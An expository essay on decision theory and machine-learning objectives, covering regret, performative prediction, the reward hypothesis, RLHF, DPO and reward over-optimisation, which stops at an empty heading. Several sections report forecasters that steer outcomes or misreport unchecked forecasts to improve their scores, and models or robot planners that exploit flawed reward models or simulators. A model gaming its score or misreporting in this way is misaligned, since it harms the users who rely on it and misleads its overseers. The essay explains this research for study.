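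A function that orders outcomes correctly can still rank gambles wrongly. Squared and absolute error always rank two certain errors the same way, but they can rank gambles differently. One example is the choice between a sure error of 1.2 and an even chance of an error of 0 or 2. The sure error has the lower expected squared error (1.44 against 2), but the gamble has the lower expected absolute error (1 against 1.2). Choosing between the two losses means deciding how much risk of a large error to accept in order to avoid a moderate one.

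Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave axioms under which a person's choices reveal both a utility function and a set of personal probabilities.

Independence is the most disputed axiom. Maximilian Kasy's lecture slides for a 2017 Harvard course present a similar theorem for decision rules, but Kasy calls independence "more up for debate" than another requirement, admissibility. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Building on a theorem that Wald published in 1947, the slides show that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule minimises some weighted average of the expected losses in the different states. Someone who rejects independence but insists on admissibility will therefore still use a rule that minimises such an average, although the theorem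 doesn't determine the weights.

### Whether to treat a patient

Suppose a doctor must choose between treating a patient and waiting, without knowing whether the patient is ill. For each state of the patient, ill or not ill, the regret of an action is the highest utility available minus the utility of the action in that state.

| Action | Utility if ill | Utility if healthy | Regret if ill | Regret if healthy |
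|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 60 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Treating has the higher expected utility when

60p + 90(1 − p) > 100(1 − p)

which simplifies to 70p > 10, or p > 1/7. Treating has the lower expected regret when

10(1 − p) < 60p

which also simplifies to p > 1/7. The agreement is no accident. For either action, expected utility and expected regret add up to 60p + 100(1 − p), the average result for a doctor who always knew the truth. Since this total is the same for both actions, the one with the higher expected utility must have the lower expected regret. At p = 0.2, for example, treating has an expected utility of 84 and an expected regret of 8, while waiting has 80 and 12. Both pairs add up to 92.

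The regrets form an ordinary loss function, with 0 for a correct decision, 10 for needless treatment and 60 for a missed illness. Dividing them by 70 gives 1/7 for needless treatment and 6/7 for a missed illness, which are the c and 1 − c that Flores and colleagues use for their decision threshold. A doctor who minimized expected 0–1 loss would follow the most probable diagnosis and treat only when p exceeded 1/2. If a patient had a 30% chance of illness, that doctor would wait, which has an expected utility of 70, although treating has an expected utility of 81.

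### Savage's case for regret

A doctor with no idea of p can't calculate either average. For such cases, Wald suggested the minimax rule, which chooses the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. According to Giocoli, Savage complained that Wald had failed to distinguish two meanings of "loss". One is negative utility, which Savage called negative income, and the other is regret. The two are equal only if the best available result in every state has zero utility.

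In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2020) gives formulas for both worst-case rules and notes that they coincide only in special cases. In the table above, both lead to treatment, which has the higher worst-case utility (60 against 0) and the lower worst-case regret (10 against 60). They can lead to different choices for a drug that helps ill patients less and harms healthy ones more.

| Action | Utility if ill | Utility if healthy | Worst utility | Regret if ill | Regret if healthy | Worst regret |
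|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 60 | **10** | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | **10** |

Treating now has the higher worst-case utility, but waiting has the lower worst-case regret. Expected utility and expected regret still lead to the same choice, which is to treat only if p exceeds 0.8.

The disagreement arises because converting utilities to regrets subtracts them from 10 in the ill column and from 100 in the healthy column. An expected-value rule weights the two columns by the same probabilities for both actions, so the conversion affects both actions equally. A worst-case rule uses only the worst column for each action, and the conversion can change which column is worst. Here, illness is the worse state for both actions when measured by utility, but the worst case for treating becomes a healthy patient when measured by regret.

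Savage objected that minimising the worst negative income is too pessimistic and can lead people to ignore evidence. In the weak drug example, suppose a free test is right 99% of the time and the doctor treats only patients who test positive. The expected utility is 9.9 if the patient is ill and 99.6 if the patient is healthy. Treating everyone guarantees at least 10, so a doctor minimising the worst negative income would ignore the test, as well as any other test that ever missed an ill patient. The regrets of following the test are only 0.1 and 0.4, so a doctor minimising the worst regret would use it.

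Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes that Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret can also lead people to ignore extensive information. A choice based on regret can also depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose surgery becomes available alongside the weak drug, with a utility of 60 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. The best result in the ill state rises from 10 to 60, so the worst regrets become 50 for the drug, 60 for waiting and 100 for surgery. The doctor now switches from waiting to the drug, although surgery is the worst option by this rule.

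Savage replied that minimax regret suits groups. An individual has personal probabilities and can maximise expected utility, but members of a group may disagree about the probabilities. Minimising the largest regret then limits how much any member has to give up, and it's no paradox if a new option leads the group to a different compromise. By 1961, however, Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

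### What a loss leaves out

In the first medical table, treating an ill patient has a utility of 60 and leaving a healthy one alone has a utility of 100, but both have a regret of 0. The subtraction removes the information that health is better than illness, and this cannot be recovered from the regrets, because adding any number to both utilities in the healthy column leaves the regrets unchanged. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, derives losses from utilities by the same subtraction. The notes describe a loss as measuring how far off a decision was relative to other possible decisions, and a utility as measuring outcomes on a more absolute scale.

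The missing information is irrelevant when the doctor chooses between treating and waiting, because neither action affects whether the patient was ill to begin with. But it matters to anyone who uses expected regret to compare populations. If 10% of patients are ill, the best policy is to wait, with an expected utility of 90 and an expected regret of 6. If everyone is ill, the best policy is to treat, with an expected utility of 60 and an expected regret of 0. Comparing the populations by expected regret would therefore favor the one where everyone is ill, even though its expected utility is lower.

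The negative of a loss, −L, is therefore a utility function for the predictor's choice, but it does not rank worlds. The same is true of the usual training losses. For example, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.0196 for a flood with a 2% chance and 0 for a flood that is certain, because the score measures the forecast's accuracy and not the flood's damage.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

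Supervised learning normally assumes that the prediction doesn't affect the label. This is true of rain forecasts but not of many predictions about social events. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their main example, a bank charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves wrong, as when a navigation system recommends a clear road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested.

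Morgenstern raised the problem in 1928, before his work with von Neumann, and concluded that it made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954. If the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even when published. The graph of outcome against forecast is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

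Such a forecast exists, but a forecaster judged by a proper scoring rule may get a better score by announcing a different one. Suppose that when a bank predicts that a class of borrowers will default with probability q, their actual probability of default becomes 0.65 + 0.1q. These numbers fit Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example.

| Forecast | Default probability it causes | Expected Brier score |
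|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.2020 |
| 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.2006 |
| 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.2000 |

If the bank starts at 0.700 and keeps refitting its model to new outcomes, its forecast moves to 0.720 and then settles at about 0.722. Perdomo and colleagues call the settled model performatively stable, because it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data don't react too strongly to the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

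A forecast of 0.750 has the lowest expected score, so it is performatively optimal, but it is inaccurate because the resulting default probability is 0.725. The exaggeration adds a small penalty for error, (0.750 − 0.725)², but it also pushes the default probability further from one half, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for lowering the loss by predicting the outcome more accurately and "steering" for lowering it by making the outcome more predictable. Proper scoring rules guarantee only that an honest forecast is best when the probability is fixed, so they don't rule out steering.

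Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, there are situations where exactly one forecast is accurate but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is almost never accurate. In their simulations with a quadratic rule, errors larger than 5 to 10% were common. For events with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as desired, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. They proved that no rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes.

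Their bank-run example shows how large the harm could be. A newspaper publishes a probability, q, that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability becomes

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. The Brier score gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected loss, 0.09, although one leaves the bank probably safe and the other probably ruins it. Neither is the forecaster's best choice. Announcing a run with certainty produces one with a probability of 94.6%, for an expected loss of only 0.054. Under log loss, which penalises certainty more heavily, the best forecast is still about 97%.

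A forecaster can also do harm by misreporting something that nobody will check. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), a client asks for the chance of success of two actions and takes the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% and 25%. Honest forecasts lead the client to the first action, and the forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for the first action, the client takes the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. This halves the client's chance of success, but the forecast for the chosen action is accurate, and the false one is never tested because the client doesn't try the first action.

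Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster with the client's own utility. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the honest forecaster expects 0.5 and the dishonest one 0.25. This aligns the forecaster's interests with the client's, but it gives the forecaster no reason to report exact probabilities, since any forecast that leads to the right action earns the same reward. Adding a proper score provides that reason, as long as the score is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has several forecasters compete for a fixed total score.

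A low loss is not always desirable either. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes school districts that predict which students may not graduate and give those students extra help. If the help works, these students graduate, and the predictions look wrong because they prompted that help. Conversely, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, so good accuracy doesn't show that a model's influence was benign.

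Ordinary training on a fixed set of records doesn't directly reward a model for steering outcomes, because the labels are the same whatever it predicts. Developers create that incentive when they score a model on outcomes that its predictions helped to cause, and select or train it for a better score. Repeated retraining on new records doesn't create it, since each round treats the latest data as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues found that this retraining leads to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts.

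### Real consequences or convenience

One view is that a loss should always come from the consequences of acting on a prediction. In *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions*, Hennig and Kutlukaya (2007) describe choosing a loss as translating an informal aim into mathematics, a step that mathematics can't settle. They see no need to keep to squared error when a computer can evaluate alternatives. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) argues for asymmetric losses in environmental decisions such as evacuations, since communities can't be kept safe "on average".

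Utility values are hard to determine. Manski notes that Wald apparently never addressed how a planner should choose a welfare function. The economist Ragnar Frisch later proposed asking politicians to choose between hypothetical policies and inferring their preferences from the answers, much as one can infer a utility from the indifference probabilities above.

The statistician Ronald Fisher rejected this approach for science. In 1955, he wrote that "in inductive inference we introduce no cost functions for faulty judgments", and he didn't assume that anyone could evaluate the consequences. A published result or a widely used model has many users with different aims, most of them unknown to its author. An accurate probability is useful to all of them because each can apply their own threshold. Convenient losses are also easier to minimise, as the earlier comparison of log loss with accuracy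 showed.

This case for convenience is strongest when the model's probabilities are exactly right, because they support the best decision for every user. Real models make errors, and the choice of loss influences which errors they make. Suppose two patients have a 10% and a 20% chance of illness, and the doctor uses the treatment threshold of 1/7, or about 14%, from the first medical table. Model A gives both patients 15%, while model B gives them 2% and 30%. Model A has the better expected Brier score and log loss, but it leads the doctor to treat the first patient needlessly, whereas model B leads to the right decision for both patients.

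If the side effects turn out to be twice as bad, treating a healthy patient has a regret of 20 instead of 10. The threshold then rises to 20/80, or 25%, so the doctor should treat neither patient. Model A now leads to the right decision for both, but model B leads the doctor to treat the second patient by mistake. A loss based on one set of consequences can therefore lead to better decisions while those consequences hold, but it risks worse ones when they change.

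## When the reward is the utility function being maximised

If a system always picks the output with the highest expected reward, then the reward is its utility function. Each available output is a gamble over rewards, and the system chooses one gamble over another exactly when the first has the higher expected reward, which is how a utility function is defined.

Suppose a program chooses between two delivery routes. The motorway earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 if there is a jam, while the back road always earns 7. The program takes the motorway, because its expected reward is 8.

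The reward describes the program's choices, which may differ from what its designer wanted. If the designer would rather have taken the back road, the program's utility function isn't the designer's. The reward is the program's utility function only if the program chooses by expected reward, and training on a reward doesn't by itself guarantee that.

### Reward and return over many steps

When a system acts many times in a row, the reward for one step is no longer its utility. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a chess program that earns rewards for taking pieces. It might find ways to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. What corresponds to utility is the return, which adds up the rewards of all the steps:

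G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 gives later rewards less weight and keeps the total finite when a task has no end. Suppose that over three steps, plan A earns rewards of 5, 0 and 0, and plan B earns 0, 4 and 4. With γ = 0.9, plan B has the higher return (6.84 against 5), but with γ = 0.5, plan A does (5 against 3). The discount rate is therefore part of the utility function, and changing it changes the goal.

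Adding a constant c to every step's reward can change the best plan if the task can end, as in the first section's example of the robot and the door. In a task that never ends, adding c raises every return by c/(1 − γ), so the best plan stays the same. The table gives the returns for a robot in a maze with an exit, using γ = 0.9.

| Reward | Leaves on step 3 | Leaves on step 10 | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
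| −1 per step | **−2.71** | −6.51 | −10 |
| +1 per step | 2.71 | 6.51 | **10** |
| +1 for leaving, 0 otherwise | **0.81** | 0.39 | 0 |

The best return in each row is in bold. The textbook treats the end of a task as a state that the robot can't leave and where every step gives a reward of 0. Changing the reward for each step in the maze from −1 to +1 doesn't change those zeros, much as the penalty for errors left "I don't know" at 0 in the quiz. If the robot also received 2 for every step after its exit, leaving quickly would again be best.

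A reward of +1 per step suits a task where the designer wants to delay the end of the attempt. In the textbook's example, a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and the attempt ends when the pole falls. The reward in the last row of the table favours leaving sooner only if it is discounted. With γ = 1, leaving on step 3 and leaving on step 10 both return 1.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) specifies exactly which preferences make this true.

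The argument starts from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, u. A reward is then easy to define, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the history's utility. But computing this reward may require remembering the whole history, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action.

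A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two possible continuations. The axiom amounts to

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Putting the same step in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it. Moving terms across shows that u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) has the same value for every continuation A. If we call this value r(t), then

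u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the formula for a return, with a discount rate that can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when such an r and γ exist, and they published a version of the theorem that a computer can check. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, so adding a constant to it is not allowed, consistent with the maze example.

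Some simple tasks break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and lights a red or a blue lamp in each. Its task is to use a different colour in each room. Let red and blue earn rewards a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second.

| Plan | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | a + d | yes |
| Blue, then red | b + c | yes |
| Red, then red | a + c | no |
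| Blue, then blue | b + d | no |

The two acceptable plans have a combined reward of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four numbers can give both acceptable plans a higher reward than both unacceptable ones. This is a version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). Another example in the paper is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, when the reward can depend on the robot's position but not on its earlier moves.

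Abel and colleagues found such failures in nearly all the settings they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no Markov reward that expressed them. They also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

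The usual fix is to add memory to the state. If the robot's description of the second room includes the colour it used in the first, a reward of 1 for using a different colour expresses the task. This also works for one of Bowling and colleagues' examples of risk aversion. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can favour this only if the state records the first result. These examples therefore show the limits of rewards without memory more than those of the hypothesis itself.

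### Whether several values fit into one number

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) raises a deeper objection, that a single number cannot represent several values at once. It argues against David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, who had claimed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

Weighted sums cannot represent some reasonable goals. Suppose a taxi company scores its plans for speed and comfort. One plan scores 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a third 4 and 4. Whatever the weights, one of the first two plans has a weighted average of at least 5, so the third never has the highest average. But someone who wants neither score to be terrible can use the smaller of the two scores as the utility, which gives 0, 0 and 4. This utility is still a single number, and it satisfies the von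 Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The limits of weighted sums therefore do not show that a single number is inadequate, although a reward of this kind would have to keep track of both totals during the journey. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which tasks with several objectives do not need this record.

Constraints are harder to handle. For example, the company might want the option with the highest expected speed score among those whose average safety margin is at least 0.

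| Route | Speed score | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −1 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the constraint. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi takes the very cautious route or whichever of the other two the company chooses. The averages are 5 for speed and 0 for safety if the company chooses the fast route, and 2 and 0.5 if it chooses the slow one. Both options meet the constraint, so the company picks the fast route. This reversal violates the independence axiom. No fixed exchange rate between the two scores can reproduce both choices, because the first requires one unit of safety to be worth more than 6 units of speed and the second requires it to be worth less than 6.

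Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained problems don't always count as goals in their sense. Whether that adequately defends the hypothesis depends on whether rationality requires independence or independence is only a convenient assumption. A regulator who caps a fleet's average emissions uses a rule of this form, and the rule seems sensible.

The completeness axiom raises a different difficulty, since some people may neither prefer justice to mercy, or mercy to justice, nor be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that rule out such incomparable values. A taxi must drive at some speed, so its choices will settle the trade-off anyway, but they don't show that its owner had a preference or was indifferent.

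Recent methods mostly postpone merging the rewards. In *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026), the rewards stay separate while a program collects data, because users often state their weights only afterwards. The aim is to collect enough data to find a near-optimal policy for every possible weighting. Some of these policies are compromises that are not optimal for any single reward. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward for each kind of human feedback and trains a set of policies on them. Even so, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the main approaches to multiple rewards still optimise the policy for a single number calculated from them.

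### Systems that consult the score when they act

Some systems compute a score for each option before choosing. For example, a planner with a map of a maze can add up the rewards along each route and take the route with the highest total, or return. If someone changes the reward for one corridor from −1 to −5, the planner uses the new value in its next plan without retraining. The return is literally the planner's utility function, within the limits of its search and the accuracy of its map.

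Many planners can't look far enough ahead to add up every reward, so they rely on a learned value function, which predicts the return from a given situation onwards. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that such a planner generally evaluates plans with the value function, not the reward function. Training makes the two similar in familiar situations, but they can differ for a plan unlike any tried before. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they judge taking it to be a bad plan, even though it would trigger the brain's reward system.

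Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. A program samples N answers from the model, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. The score is the utility function of the whole procedure, which maximises it over only those N answers, although the language model itself may never have used the score.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to simulated robot arms. A trained model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each sequence, and a formula scores that result, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, then repeats the process.

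### From human comparisons to a reward

Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers often train a reward model on people's judgements. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

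probability that a person prefers A = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

| Score difference | Chance that a person prefers the higher-scored answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

This is the logistic model from the section on common losses, with the score difference as its input. Developers fit it with log loss. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, but the person chose B. The model gave that choice a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. Gradient descent raises the score of B and lowers the score of A, and the loss has a slope of size 0.73 with respect to each score. If the person had chosen A, the scores would have moved the other way, with a slope of size 0.27.

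Up to this point the work is ordinary supervised learning, with pairs of answers as inputs and choices as labels. The developer then freezes the parameters of the reward model and trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The second stage thus maximises the function learned in the first. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

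The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change these differences, so the loss stays the same. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, and scores for different prompts can't be compared. This causes no problem in the second stage, because the language model always chooses between answers to one prompt, and adding the same amount to all their scores acts like the baselines described earlier.

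The differences between scores are harder to interpret. Even if a reward model fitted people's comparisons perfectly, its score would not be anyone's utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility by asking which gambles people would accept, but a reward model learns from how consistently people choose one answer over another. If 95% of people prefer a clean answer to one full of spelling mistakes, and 95% prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, the difference in score is about 3 in both cases. The second stage maximises the expected score, so it gives the two differences equal weight, although few people would risk a dangerous answer as readily as a misspelt one.

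The formula also forces preferences into a single ranking. Suppose one person ranks three answers A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of each of these preferences, when the true figure is 67%. *LEMUR* notes that other models can represent such cycles, and treats cycles as a separate problem from having several objectives.

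### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

A reward model has seen only certain kinds of answer, and its scores for anything very different are guesses. Developers therefore limit how far training can move the language model from where it started. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it, the standard objective is

expected score − β × KL(π, π₀)

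Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that π gives. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as π favours answers that were improbable under π₀.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an exponential of its score and rescales the results to add up to 1:

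π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the rescaling factor for the prompt. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the starting model gives a probability of 10% to the better one, whose score is higher by 1.

| Penalty strength β | Final probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0 | 100% |

With any penalty above zero, the best policy gives the worse answer some of the time. No fixed utility for answers would lead to these particular mixtures, because the penalty depends on the whole set of probabilities, not on which answer the model gives. No fixed reward can replace log loss for the same reason. So, strictly speaking, the learned score is the utility function in the second stage only when β is zero.

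### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The method starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the score:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. We therefore don't need to compute Z, a sum over every possible answer that has far too many terms to compute. In the example with β = 1, the better answer went from 10% to 23.2% and the worse one from 90% to 76.8%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.84 and −0.16, and their difference is 1, the original score difference.

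DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and takes the log loss. If people preferred answer w to answer l, the loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Gradient descent on this loss changes the language model directly, with no sampling and no policy gradient. The reward hasn't disappeared, since anyone can recover its differences from the probabilities of the trained model.

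The two routes have the same optimum if the models are flexible enough and the comparisons cover the possible answers well. In practice they can produce different models. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. The probability taken from both answers then goes to answers that nobody compared.

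### What happens when the reward model is wrong

Choosing the answer with the highest score tends to select answers whose scores are too high. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers have a flaw, such as an unjustifiably confident tone, that makes the reward model score them above all others. Of the remaining answers, 60% are correct, and the reward model always ranks those above the wrong ones. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer when at least one of the N samples is correct and none has the flaw.

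| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 59% | 94% | 85% | 37% | 0.7% |

The reward model scores 99% of the answers correctly, and choosing the highest-scoring answer from a few samples improves quality a great deal. With 500 samples, however, there is almost always at least one flawed answer, and a flawed answer is selected because it scores highest. The average score of the selected answers still rises as the number of samples grows. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

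Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2023. Because asking people about millions of answers is hard, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimised against the proxies. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then peaked and fell. Later work found the same rise and fall with direct methods such as DPO, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

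Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-N on questions with known answers, so they did not need a gold model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generated the candidate answers, and an open reward model called OASST scored them. They compared three ways of selecting an answer. Their remedy, the "caution" penalty, is explained below.

| Test | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
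|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Score | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Score minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Score | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Score minus penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | Score | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Score minus penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

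The penalty comes from a second network, which learns to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so its error indicates how far an answer is from the typical ones. Subtracting this error from the score nearly removed the decline on GSM8K, which supplied the second network's training questions. But on the other two tests, selecting the most typical answer without using the reward model did even better. The penalty helps on those tests largely because the reward model was already bad at selecting answers.

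Aouad and colleagues tested how much extra comparison data would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. That peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. When M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) grows by only 40%.

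For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results rule out fast growth, but they don't distinguish √(log M) from log M for that proxy. For the larger proxies, trained on error-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

Their theory also implies that, if the true scores of answers are normally distributed, the gain over the starting model can't exceed a constant times the square root of K or of roughly log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence from the starting model and M is the number of comparisons. Increasing K beyond about log M therefore doesn't raise this limit. Best-of-N has a divergence of approximately log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 8.0 for 8,192, so if K is kept in line with log M, N can grow roughly in proportion to M. The bound doesn't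 determine whether the true score will level off or collapse when K goes beyond log M.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as selection becomes stronger. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Khattar and colleagues observed more than one of these patterns in robots. They put deliberate errors into the simulator that scored the robots' movements and compared it with an accurate one on 60 tasks.

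| | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| N = 75, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, even a faulty score was better than none, though most of the gain in safety was lost. Some tasks went much worse. When the simulator misjudged the positions of objects, the robot handed over a soda can in 5 of 10 attempts with N = 5 but in only 1 of 10 with N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such tasks because they showed the effect strongly, and ten attempts is a small sample. They also cite Bakshi and Bose (2026), who found that planning with a reward learned from human preferences cut the true return by up to 76%.

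A stricter safety rule did not solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues tried discarding every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and choosing the best of the rest. When the simulator predicted positions inaccurately, the number of unsafe choices that it had predicted to be safe rose from 95 with 5 candidate movements to 161 with 75. No rule that relies only on the simulator's predictions can catch these errors.

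Wang and colleagues argue that such failures result from compressing many human values into one number. That number still reflects easily recognised features, such as length, formatting and a deferential tone, and optimisation then exaggerates them. Checking answers by program doesn't fully solve this problem, because a valid proof and an invented argument that reaches the right result receive the same reward. The hypothesis fits the measurements, but such failures can also occur without compression. With the robots, the formula stayed the same, and errors in predicting its inputs were enough to cause failure.

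Less aggressive selection helps somewhat. Khattar and colleagues chose candidates at random, with probabilities that rose exponentially with the score, instead of always taking the top one. This distribution has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. At N = 75, random selection raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% with a simulated arm that responded too strongly to commands, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with misjudged positions. The best degree of randomness varied with the kind of error.

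## Whether a trained model pursues the score it was trained on

Most trained models do not compute a loss or reward when they produce an output, unlike a planner, which adds up rewards each time it chooses a route, or best-of-N selection, which scores every answer before returning one. The training program computes the loss or reward and uses it to adjust the model's parameters. Once training ends, a developer can delete the code that computes the score, and the model will give the same outputs as before. Whether the model pursues that score, some other goal or nothing at all is a separate question.

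### Optimised for a goal, or optimising for it

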